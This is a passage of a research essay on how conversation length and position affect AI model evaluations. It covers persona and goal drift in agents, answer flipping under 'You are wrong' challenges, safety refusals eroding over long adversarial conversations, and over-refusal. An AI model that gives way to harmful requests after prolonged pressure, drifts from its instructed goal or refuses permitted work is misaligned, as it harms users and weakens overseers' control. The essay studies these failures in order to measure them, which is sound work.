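The results count against rapid, runaway drift over eight to ten turns. But we would also expect them if the models didn't drift and differed from GPT-4.1 by a roughly constant amount from the start. If GPT-4.1 drifted in the same direction as the model under test, the divergence between them wouldn't show that drift.

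For a pass-or-fail item, a leveling curve can replace the linear slope in the position model:

logit P(success) = fresh-session value − total drop × (1 − *r*^position)

Here *r* is the share of the remaining drop that is still to come after each further turn. Suppose that success is 90% in a fresh session, the total drop is 1.5 logits and *r* is 0.8. A linear slope of −0.134 logits per turn would give the same success rate after 10 turns, but the two would then separate:

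| Turns before the probe | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveling curve | 90% | 77% | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Linear slope | 90% | 82% | 70% | 38% | 4% |

Probes only in fresh sessions and at turn 10 can't distinguish these two curves. Even if both curves were known exactly, telling them apart at turn 5 would take roughly 400 independent answers, compared with about 20 at turn 20. A study therefore needs some early probes to detect the bend and some well beyond the point where the curve should have flattened.

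It also needs repeated probes of the same sessions. If a model permanently stops following a rule within the first ten turns in 30% of sessions and always follows it in the other 70%, average compliance falls from 100% to 70% and stays there. This looks like an equilibrium, although no single session settles at 70%.

Results from longer conversations are less reassuring than those in *Drift No More?*. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared six conditions, each with 200 simulated conversations of 28 turns, and modeled the decline in persona scores as two linear phases. Repeating the full persona or prompting the model to reflect on it slowed the second phase by 22 to 38%. Telling the model which behavior to correct, whenever its drift crossed a threshold, slowed that phase by 87%. Even so, the average persona score in that condition fell from 26.6 to 18.9, compared with 26.3 to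 13.2 when the software repeated the full persona at three fixed times. The decline might still level off after turn 28.

### Challenging the same answer ten times

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a multiple-choice question and then sent the same short follow-up nine times, either "Think again," "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong." On about 3,000 mathematics questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy started at 41% and fell as low as 29% when the model was told it was wrong. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to as low as 19.1%. These are small or older models, and in this test they answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

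The number of turns wasn't the main cause. When He and colleagues repeated 500 questions nine times without any follow-up, Gemini's accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8%.

They describe the changes with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. An answer is either right or wrong, and each challenge can flip it:

next accuracy = accuracy × (1 − chance of dropping a right answer) + (1 − accuracy) × chance of correcting a wrong one

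long-run accuracy = chance of correcting ÷ (chance of correcting + chance of dropping)

Suppose that each challenge makes a model drop 35% of its right answers and correct 5% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy then approaches 12.5% with repeated challenges. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 29% after one challenge, but if it starts at 10%, it rises to 11%.

GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and gained roughly two points over the turns with all three follow-ups. He and colleagues think random switching may explain the gain, and they are probably right, since a model that is nearly always wrong has few right answers to lose and sometimes switches to the right letter by luck. The rise therefore doesn't mean that reconsidering helped.

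The chain also gives a curve that levels off, this time with a clear mechanism, but the long-run level can be far outside the observed range. With "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy on the mathematics questions never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, but its estimated long-run accuracy was 25.8%.

None of this can substitute for measuring a position effect on new items. The tenth answer to a challenged question depends on the ninth by design, so ten turns on each of 3,000 questions count as 3,000 items, not 30,000. A user who writes "You are wrong" may also know something, so a model that gives the challenge some weight isn't necessarily malfunctioning. A new question at turn 10 contains no such hint. An evaluator could test whether a long history makes a model give in more easily by asking a question and challenging the answer once, both in fresh sessions and after 40 turns of other work.

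### Twelve facts over 200 turns

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) found that, contrary to their expectations, models did not forget what they were told at the start of a session. Ma and Liu first gave a model 12 facts and rules, such as a project's code name or an order never to reveal a secret key. Each later user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. In every turn, the model had to summarize the session or answer a question that depended on the facts.

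GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when Ma and Liu ran out of time. A DeepSeek model kept all 12 for the full 200 turns. When the user tried to change the code name, GPT-4o pointed out the original and asked for clarification. Leaving things out was apparently a bigger problem than forgetting, because in another of their experiments GPT-4o gave only five of the eight or more points that a single prompt requested.

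This null result is real but narrow. The models kept restating the facts in their summaries, so at turn 150 a model could copy them from a recent reply without using turn 1. The summaries may have worked like the reminders that prevented errors in Serval's counting experiment. The models could have passed even if the opening message had dropped out of the context window. Ma and Liu say it never did, but they assume about 500 tokens per turn, which is low for messages of 400 to 800 words.

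The number of conversations also matters because checks within one conversation are far from independent. Twelve facts over 200 turns make 2,400 checks, but Ma and Liu appear to have run one conversation per model. Two conversations without a mistake are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 78% per conversation.

The test also mostly measured recall, whereas Claude Code in McMillan's study had to apply its comment rule while writing functions. A model could probably recite such a rule and still fail to apply it, so a recall test can't replace a compliance test.

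### Questionnaires against behavior

A similar gap exists between what models report about a persona and how they act it out. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gives models the persona of a particular user and checks whether they stick to it in surveys, chats, websites and apps. For tastes in food, the median pass rate was 81.2% in surveys and 49.3% in chats, a difference of about 1.5 logits. For media, the rate fell from 85.1% to 49.0%. Default options and persuasive counteroffers easily swayed the models. They stuck to traits related to health and values much better.

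Models' self-reports and observers' ratings can also move in different directions during a conversation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), five models played patients through nine exchanges of neutral talk. After every third exchange, each model filled in a standard symptom questionnaire as the patient, and AI observers rated how the patient had come across. The patients' own scores rose for four of the five models. The observers' ratings rose in parallel for Gemini and DeepSeek but fell for GPT 5.4. With GPT OSS, both fell, but the observers' ratings fell faster. A study using only the questionnaire would have reported that GPT 5.4's patients were getting worse, even though the observers rated them as improving.

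*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated students with different ADHD profiles, gives its questionnaire in a copy of the dialogue, as *ContextEcho* does with its probes. The study's observers, who don't know the persona's instructions, see only the three turns since the last checkpoint, so an early impression can't carry over into a later rating.

The choice of judge can affect scores more than the turn number does. *CoMPASS* (2026) used two AI judges to score 800 conversations for replies that encourage users to treat a chatbot as a close companion. The judges ranked the conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.80 on the overall score, but one gave a 0 to 52.4% of turns and the other to 8.9%. If a 0 counted as a pass, switching judges would change the pass rate by 2.4 logits.

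### An instruction check as an item

The position model can absorb a difference like that if it includes a term for the judge:

logit P(pass) = ability − difficulty − severity of this judge + slope × position

If one judge scores every position with the same severity, that severity cancels out of the slope, but it still affects comparisons of pass rates between studies that used different judges.

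A severity term can't correct for a vague criterion. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people and an AI judge applied the same checklist to 100 pairs of responses. Agreement scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.91 on whether a response fit the assigned persona, which the raters could check against a written description. The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.69 on whether the style stayed consistent across turns. The people also disagreed about how strictly a model has to keep to its earlier commitments. An instruction check therefore needs a written rule that settles such cases in advance, preferably one that a program can apply.

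The rule must also require the same thing at every position. In Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task, the user asks for a slightly more conversational style at turn 2, a personal anecdote at turn 3, and stronger departures later. The system prompt makes the original rules mandatory, so going along with the user counts as a failure, though it would be the right response in many products. The pressure to break the rules grows with each turn, which makes later items harder. Making the same conflicting request at different turns in different sessions would fix this.

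Repeated checks of one rule aren't separate items the way different questions are. Once a model has left out a required closing line, self-conditioning can lead it to leave the line out again, so the failures across thirty checks in one session can all stem from a single lapse. Even with copied sessions, the evaluator should record whether the model had already broken the rule before each probe. The evaluator should also use many rules and many sessions, since a slope from a single rule may not generalize well to others.

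## Safety behavior in long conversations and transcripts

A model that refuses a dangerous request at the start of a conversation may agree to it after an hour of argument. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed three open-weight models through as many as 51 replies, far more than most tests of this kind. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building a weapon.

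A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. An automated judge, the safety classifier Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe. The study measures position as depth, which counts every message after the opening request. The model's first reply is at depth 1, its sixth at depth 11 and its 51st at depth 101. These are the shares of safe replies:

| Model and request | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
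|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure covers only the replies at that depth, so the fall doesn't come simply from giving the user more chances to succeed.

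### Why a straight line doesn't fit

On the medical request, Gemma's three rates of safe replies are 1.73, −0.49 and −1.73 in logits. The rate falls by about 0.44 logits per reply up to depth 11, and by only 0.03 per reply after that. A straight line from the first point to the last would predict 80% safe replies at depth 11, but the measured share was 38%. Extending the early slope to depth 101 would predict about one safe reply in 800 million. A curve that levels off would fit much better, though three points are too few to establish its shape.

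The points also come from two sampling schemes. For depth 11, Salmani and Lewis built ten complete trees for each model and request. The model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two answers to each, and the branching continued until each tree had 2,048 replies at depth 11. For depth 101, they ran 2,500 conversations without branches. They report that the two experiments agree at the depths they share, but the later slope still connects a point from one experiment to a point from the other.

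The trees contain less independent evidence than their size suggests, because all 2,048 final replies in a tree descend from the same two first replies. Ten trees have only 20 first replies, so Gemma's 85% is presumably 17 out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from 64% to 95%. The bend is probably real, because even at 64% the early slope would be −0.21 per reply, several times steeper than the later one.

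If a conversation never became safe again after its first unsafe reply, Gemma's hazard would be about 15% per reply up to depth 11 and 2% afterward. As with METR's software tasks, a mixture of conversations that go wrong almost at once and others that stay safe for a long time could produce this pattern, even if the hazard doesn't fall within each conversation. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations measure the time to the first unsafe reply and how often models recover, which would help distinguish these explanations.

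### Late requests are not early requests

Measuring a position effect would require placing the same request at different depths, but here the simulated user writes each message in response to the model's last reply, so the message at depth 100 differs from the opening request. By then the conversation also contains dozens of earlier attempts and any help the model has already given, so pressure grows along with length. Each model also plays the user in its own conversations, so the three models face different simulated users and can't be ranked from the table. Salmani and Lewis don't try to rank them or claim that length alone causes the decline.

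They argue that increasingly harmful user messages can't fully explain why the model's replies became less safe. The judge also scored the user's messages, and the share it rated safe generally rose over the conversation. After depths of 30 to 40, that share was often near or above half, while the model's replies continued to get less safe. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have led to safer replies.

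This is decent evidence against the explanation that the user became more openly harmful. But a user who is already getting help no longer needs to argue, and can ask for more in words that look harmless on their own, so the model's decline could have caused the milder messages. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message rated safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly.

The results are also uncertain because the judge's standards may change with the length of the transcript. The paper mentions comparing scores for each reply in its full context with scores for the reply alone, but does not report the result.

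To make the cause clearer, an evaluator could insert the same harmful request, unrelated to the rest of the conversation, at several depths in hostile conversations. The controls would be the usual fresh session and equally long conversations with a friendly user. If refusals weakened only in the hostile conversations, pressure would be responsible. If they weakened in the friendly ones too, length would be the more likely cause.

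### The same harmful task with unrelated text

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested long contexts without a persistent user. They took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which consisted of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. They used the versions of the tasks with the most detailed instructions, which every model could complete without padding.

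Padding with random tokens raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate and lowered Grok 4 Fast's. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens, a rise of 2.5 logits, but it refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding. At 200,000 tokens it refused about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but half the original rate according to the results section, which would make the drop either 3.6 or 1.8 logits. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not fall as the padding grew.

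Grok refused less often in this test but did not become more dangerous. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it had apparently lost the ability to carry out any task. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. Perhaps the model could no longer identify the task. A yes-or-no refusal score would not distinguish these cases, so evaluators need to record refusal, compliance and failure separately.

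These refusal rates come from runs with the padding after the task, which resembles an early request followed by a lot of text rather than the newest request in a session. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding first, the ability to complete harmful tasks declined more slowly in the two models they compared. The slower decline is a safety concern because it means that an agent with a long history can still do harm.

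*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) has a similar control. It keeps 100 harmful objectives fixed and tests them with no surrounding text, 16,000 tokens of it, and 64,000 tokens. But the model has to infer the harmful aim from the context. If refusals fell with length in such a test, the model might have become more willing to help, or it might have failed to notice the aim. Asking it afterward what the request was for would help distinguish these two explanations.

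A much shorter history can also change how often models refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models the same 60 requests in fresh conversations and after one earlier exchange. All nine complied less often than in a fresh conversation when they had just answered a harmless related question. When they had just refused a request on another subject, seven complied less often and two more often. One exchange adds very little text, so its content must matter more than its length.

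Increasing caution may also be a practical problem in deployed models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, lists "caution that builds up" among the patterns specific to that model.

### Over-refusal and unsafe compliance

More refusals late in a session are an improvement only if the model still helps with harmless requests. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, measure both kinds of error in agents. Their sessions average 14.7 turns and take place in simulated workplaces with files, databases and messages. Each session ends in one of five outcomes:

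- the agent completes a permitted task safely
- it correctly refuses a prohibited action
- it carries out a prohibited action (unsafe completion)
- it refuses or obstructs a permitted one (over-refusal)
- a technical failure leaves the outcome unresolved

The right answer can change during a session. An agent may have permission to share a report at turn 3 but not at turn 12, because the approval has expired or the recipient has changed. Asif and colleagues therefore judge each action by the rules in force when the agent takes it. Some scenarios also have a matched version in which the rules permit the action, like the harmless counterpart a safety probe needs.

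Across the 13 models, unsafe completion and over-refusal rates rise together, with a correlation of 0.94. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe completion rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 7%, while Mistral Large 3 had 58% and 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clearest exception, at 4% and 17%. If the models differed mainly in caution, one rate would tend to fall as the other rose, so they seem to differ mostly in how well they recognize what the rules allow.

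That comparison is between models, so a single model could still become more cautious or more compliant as a session goes on. Asif and colleagues found that some failures came only after several safe steps, and they also tracked agents that refused and later gave in. But in many of their scenarios the simulated user adapts to the agent's replies, so late failures again mix the effect of pressure with the effect of session length.

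### Goal drift in agents

An agent can also depart from its instructions without anyone making a harmful request. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a simulation where an agent manages an investment fund. Its instructions are to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. Emails and news articles then push it toward the other goal, though they never order it to switch. The main score compares runs with and without this pressure:

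goal drift = share of budget invested as instructed, without pressure − the same share, with pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its budget as instructed when there is no pressure and 60% when there is, the score is 0.2. The subtraction removes most of any decline that would happen without pressure as the run gets longer, so the score measures the effect of pressure, even though the researchers describe goal drift as a change over time.

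Over 30 rounds of trading, the four models scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions only stated the profit goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling the agents to ignore everything but their assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every case. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

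In another setting, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal as a step toward its main goal, and then switch back. It drifted more when the first phase was longer. A longer first phase adds both more text and more examples of the behavior the agent must later stop. Arike and colleagues found signs that agents copy earlier patterns more as the context grows, so the length of the context and the earlier examples may both contribute to drift.

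### Drift that passes from one model to another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the effect of a history's content from the effect of its length. They reran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They then had these models take over for ten rounds from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted during its own 30 rounds.

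Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had been steady on their own but drifted when given histories in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Models that reason before acting generally drifted less, although only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal. The histories with and without drift had the same number of rounds, so length alone can't explain the change. The effect resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which errors in a transcript lead to more errors.

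Some of this inherited drift may come from the portfolio, which the new model takes over from GPT-4o-mini along with the conversation, because the study's score counts everything the portfolio holds. In a related experiment, several models invested all their new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. All the takeovers in the main test started from a single GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might give different results.

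Departing from a goal isn't always a safety failure. Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent is told to put insured patients first, while staff messages and patient deaths push it to put the sickest first. Many people would prefer an agent that drifts from its instructions and treats the sickest first.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming work. Agents increasingly broke their instructions when pressured with appeals to a safety-related value, such as security or privacy. GPT-5 mini drifted most toward these values, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Pressure significantly increased drift in all the models, but the number of steps had a much less consistent effect. Goal drift therefore seems to depend more on what happens during a session than on how long it lasts.

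### What developers report about deployed models

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. This acknowledgment is important evidence that the problem occurs outside experiments. However, OpenAI gives no rates, and a user's distress or persistence can also grow as a real conversation of this kind gets longer.

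Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test made of long conversations especially likely to cause failures. The company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on this test, and reported that the newest version of GPT-5 maintained its reliability better over long conversations than its predecessor. The test covers difficult cases, so 95% isn't an estimate of reliability in ordinary use.

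A further update made ChatGPT give *more* weight to the conversation history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking question can mean something different after signs of distress. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The size of these gains is hard to judge without the starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first is 0.8 logits and the second is 1.8. These conversations can't serve as fixed probes of a position effect, because a model *should* respond differently to them at turn 50 than at turn 1.

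OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, includes similar tests, in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra did significantly better on them than earlier models. The card also describes simulated attackers that adapt over several turns. Astra succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. As with long chains of steps, the success rate falls as the number of attempts grows, even if the model resists each attempt equally well.

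Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, gives separate results for single messages and for conversations with a simulated user. For conversations, it also compares the model without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and with the one used on claude.ai:

| Subject | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai prompt |
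|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.7% | 90% | 88% |

The two tests use different material and different scoring, so the fall from 99.3% to 60% is not a position effect. A conversation passes only if the model responds appropriately throughout, which gives the model more chances to fail, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If every reply independently had a 99.3% chance of being appropriate, a conversation of 20 replies would pass 87% of the time, and the pass rate would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies.

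A conversation can also fail without containing instructions for self-harm. One weakness Anthropic describes is that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, in replies that otherwise discouraged it and directed the user to other people for help. The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, about what a sample of 50 conversations would give, so the differences from other recent Claude models on this test could be due to chance.

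The rise from 60% to 94% with the claude.ai prompt is large (2.3 logits), and the model's weights were the same. Results from long conversations without a system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how a product with one behaves. Anthropic's reviewers also saw the model occasionally relax a limit it had already set, and the company lists holding to such judgments in long conversations as an area for improvement.

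For suicide and self-harm, the card reports refusal rates on harmless requests only for single messages: 0% without a system prompt and 0.45% with the claude.ai prompt. It is therefore unclear whether the prompt also makes the model too cautious later in a conversation. An evaluator could test this with equally long conversations in which a user talks about a painful subject but asks only for things the model should provide.

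## Whether evaluations should report position-adjusted scores

An evaluator who has tested a model at several positions still has to decide what to publish. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for models A and B in the invented position study.

### Five ways to report the same results

Let *s*(*p*) be the success rate on a fixed set of items when *p* turns come before the item. An evaluator could publish:

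- the first-position score, *s*(0), which is success in a fresh session
- the score at a stated reference position, such as *s*(40)
- the slope, or the change in the logit of *s*(*p*) per turn
- the whole curve, meaning *s*(*p*) at every position tested, with margins of error
- a session-weighted average, which multiplies *s*(*p*) at each position by the share of use that occurs there and adds up the results

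A position-adjusted score uses answers from different positions to estimate what the score would be if every item appeared at the same position, usually the first. In the table, "early" use has the success rate of a fresh session, and "late" use has the success rate measured after 40 turns.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 88% | 84% |
| After 40 turns | 76% | 82% |
| Slope, in logits per turn | −0.021 | −0.004 |
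| Average if 80% of use is early | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Average if 80% of use is late | 78.4% | 82.4% |

The two averages are equal when 40% of use comes late in a session. A buyer with mostly short sessions should prefer A, and one with mostly long sessions should prefer B. B has the better slope, but slope is a poor measure to publish alone, because a model that fails almost everything from the start also has a slope near zero.

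A report that weights scores by session length has to state whether the weights count requests or sessions, because the choice can reverse a ranking. For example, if nine sessions have 5 requests each, one has 100, and every request after the twentieth in a session counts as late, then 80 of the 145 requests are late, although only one session in ten is long. Averaged over requests, B leads by 82.9% to 81.4%. Averaged over sessions, A leads by 87.0% to 83.8%. The average over requests suits a company that pays for every failed request, and the average over sessions describes the experience of a typical user.

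### The case for adjustment

Ong (2019), in *Are All Cognitive Items Equally Prone to Position Effects?*, points out that two examinees of equal ability can get different scores if the same question comes early for one and late for the other. Similarly, an AI model may get two different scores if one laboratory runs 50 tasks in fresh sessions and another runs them one after another in a single session. Adjusting both scores to estimate how the model would do if every task came first would make them comparable. Rose, Nagy and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Multiple Item Context Effects With Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, make this argument for human tests. They warn that ignoring position can bias estimates of ability and difficulty, and argue that modeling it allows fair comparisons between versions of a test.

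Rotating the order of items is only a partial substitute for adjusting scores. Cascella, in a working paper for Italy's national testing institute, cites the point that balanced booklets remove the bias from a group's average but not from the result of a student who took one booklet. A leaderboard ranks individual models, so their scores need adjusting unless each model goes through the full set of orders.

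Routine checks may miss position effects. *IRT Scaling of the Tests in PISA Longitudinal Assessment 2012/2013* reports that conventional tests showed no meaningful change in question difficulty between two rounds, but a model that included booklet effects showed position effects in both.

Adjusting scores for position also separates skill from endurance. *A Multilevel Study of Position Effects in PISA Achievement Tests* (2018) found that performance declined more steeply among boys and, in science and mathematics, among students from immigrant families. An unadjusted gap between groups therefore combines differences in what students know with differences in how well they keep going. In AI models, these two problems may need different remedies. Opening new sessions more often could help a model whose performance declines steeply, but it won't help one that already fails in fresh sessions.

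Pohl argues in *Reframing Rankings in Educational Assessments* that reported scores combine competence with test-taking behavior, in different ways for different examinees. But Pohl doesn't want to treat that behavior as a mere nuisance. According to a Freie Universität Berlin press release about a 2021 article by Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier, country rankings can change with the weight given to each aspect of test-taking. Models A and B switch ranks for much the same reason.

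### The case against adjustment

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *Some thoughts on analytical choices in the scaling model for test scores*, reply to that article and argue that official results should leave out statistical terms for test-taking behavior. Most of their argument concerns skipped questions and response times, and they mention performance decline only as another behavior that someone could try to remove, but much of the argument also applies to position.

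Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that the design of a test should define what its score means. Experts choose questions to represent a subject, students answer them under set conditions, and the score summarizes the answers. If a statistical model determines how much each answer counts, changing the model changes what the score measures. Robitzsch and Lüdtke don't accept a better fit to the data as sufficient reason to change the model, since more complex models will almost always fit better.

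They also object that the adjustment differs between countries, so countries no longer share one scoring rule. The same problem arises with AI models. For example, two models could each pass 76% of probes after 40 turns, one with A's slope and the other with B's. Their adjusted first-position scores would be 88% and 78%, so the model that declines faster would get more credit for the same late performance. These scores correctly estimate how each model would do in a fresh session, but they would mislead someone choosing a model for long sessions.

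Robitzsch and Lüdtke also worry about manipulation, because a country could advise its students to skip questions they don't know. If AI leaderboards used only first-position scores, developers would be tempted to make changes that raised those scores even if late performance got worse. If leaderboards used only slopes, a developer could improve its ranking by making its model worse at the start.

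The adjusted score can also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the decline. If the evaluator had tested A only after 20 turns (84%) and 40 turns (76%), extending a straight line on the logit scale back to the start would give 90%. A curve that stays flat for the first 20 turns would give 84%, the same as B. The evaluator couldn't tell from those two positions which is right.

Another objection is that the adjusted score describes no real session, since nobody taking an exam answers every question first. But many people do use AI models this way, opening a new chat for each question, so a first-position score is meaningful for them. A single score "after 40 turns" is more doubtful because it averages over very different histories. Rose and colleagues analyzed a test of mathematics, science and reading taken by about 1,600 German vocational students, and found that the order of the subjects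 strongly changed the position effects. Similarly, forty turns of debugging may affect a model differently from forty turns of travel planning.

One correction may not suit every question in a test. Ong gave two low-stakes college tests in different orders and found that position affected easy and long questions more than hard and short ones. A correction based on the average slope would be too small for some questions and too large for others.

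Most of these objections are weaker for AI models than for students, because an evaluator can copy a session and measure the same items at each position. Robitzsch and Lüdtke object to letting a statistical model define the score, not to testing under two sets of conditions. An evaluator can publish the measured success rates in fresh sessions and after 40 turns, which shows readers how much of the result depends on position without any extrapolation. The statistical model is then useful for calculating margins of error and estimating success rates between tested positions, which are much safer uses than extrapolating beyond them.

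### What testing standards ask

Three professional associations jointly publish the main American rules for tests, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its chapter *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (AERA, 2014) attributes variation in scores to measurement error when that variation is inconsistent with the definition of the construct, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

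Whether a position effect is an error therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A decline over the session is an error if the benchmark is meant to measure skill at fixing isolated bugs, but it is part of the result if the benchmark is meant to measure skill at maintaining a program through a day of requests. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which about 22% had no definition of what they measured.

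*Analyzing the context of large-scale educational assessments using multilevel latent variable modeling* (Rohm, 2022) summarizes other parts of the *Standards*. These list aspects of the test context among the possible sources of irrelevant variation. They recommend evaluating the sources of error likely to matter most and reporting separate standard errors where precision probably differs between groups. By analogy, an AI evaluation should report a margin of error for each position, because sessions become less alike as they continue and late results may be less precise than early ones.

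Equating puts scores from different versions of a test on the same scale. In *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test*, Dorans and Kingston (1982) advise that if a type of question is sensitive to its context, the questions used for equating should have the same position in the old and new versions. For AI evaluations, this means that anchor probes should stay at the same positions when a benchmark changes or a new model comes out. Moving a probe from turn 10 to turn 40 could make the new model look worse than the old one.

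### Choosing a score by its purpose

In an exam, the slope is often a nuisance. A school testing whether a student can read doesn't usually want the result to depend on whether reading came before or after mathematics. But psychometricians dispute whether endurance is part of the ability, and the Brazilian wage data suggest that employers value endurance.

For an agent, the decline may be what the user needs to know. Someone who leaves an agent to work through 60 requests overnight gets little help from a score that removes the effect of the first 59. Truong and colleagues make a related point about long interactive evaluations, where change within the session may be what the evaluation is meant to measure rather than a confound.

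A curve can also help a developer decide when to open a new session, which a single score can't do. If the developer wants at least 80% success, interpolating between A's results puts the limit at about turn 30. B stays above 80% throughout the tested range. The developer would still need to check that a new session works better, since the agent would lose what it had learned about the project.

The National Academy of Education's *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (2020) distinguishes two common uses of a student's score: comparing it with a fixed threshold and comparing it with another student's score. The same two uses require different tests of AI models. To rank two models, an evaluator has to test both at the same positions and with the same kinds of history. Checking a model against a threshold requires testing it at the positions where people will use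 it, because a pass in a fresh session is weak evidence that the model would also pass at turn 40.

The first-position score is a reasonable main result for research on how fast basic capabilities are improving. It takes little compute to measure, it doesn't depend on which session history the evaluator chooses, and most benchmarks already report it. But it misleads readers who take it as a prediction for long sessions.

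### Safety scores

An average can be accurate and still hide a serious problem. For example, a model might receive 100,000 requests that it should refuse, 95,000 early in a session and 5,000 late, and wrongly comply with 0.1% of the early ones and 5% of the late ones. The weighted average of 99.7% correct refusals would look reassuring, but 250 of the 345 failures would come from the 5% of requests that arrive late. Adjusting to the first position would raise the score to 99.9% and completely hide the higher failure rate late in sessions.

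Weights based on ordinary use are also wrong for measuring the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose when to ask. If a model is easier to persuade after 50 turns, people who want harmful help can continue a session for 50 turns before asking for it. The relevant number is then the highest failure rate at any position they can reach. Safety reports should give that rate, and the rate at the latest position tested, alongside any average.

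The highest measured failure rate tends to overstate the true worst-case rate. If the true failure rate is 5% at all five tested positions and the evaluator runs 100 trials at each, the highest of the five measured rates will average about 7.6% by chance. Running new trials at the position that looked worst removes this bias. The result still covers only the histories the evaluator tried, and a determined attacker may find a worse one.

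Whether safety belongs on an ability scale is also debatable. Truong and colleagues leave it out of their framework because the right response depends on context and values. They accept that the same mathematics could in principle describe safety scores, but they question what the resulting number would mean. They still use safety data for two of their illustrations, including the rise and fall in the estimated "safety ability" of GPT-3.5.

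That inconsistency doesn't undermine their reason, but the reason applies mainly to requests whose right answer changes during a conversation. Position models can still be useful for safety if evaluators use them only for items that have the same right answer at every turn, such as the customer database probe, and report judgment-dependent items separately, along with the rule they used to identify them.

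### What evaluations report now

Standard benchmarks mostly use fresh sessions, so their scores are first-position scores, though they aren't labeled that way. Developers' safety reports have begun to include long conversations, but a pass rate for whole conversations doesn't show where the failures occur. For example, the 60% pass rate for suicide and self-harm conversations in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 would be the same whether the failures came at the second reply or the twentieth.

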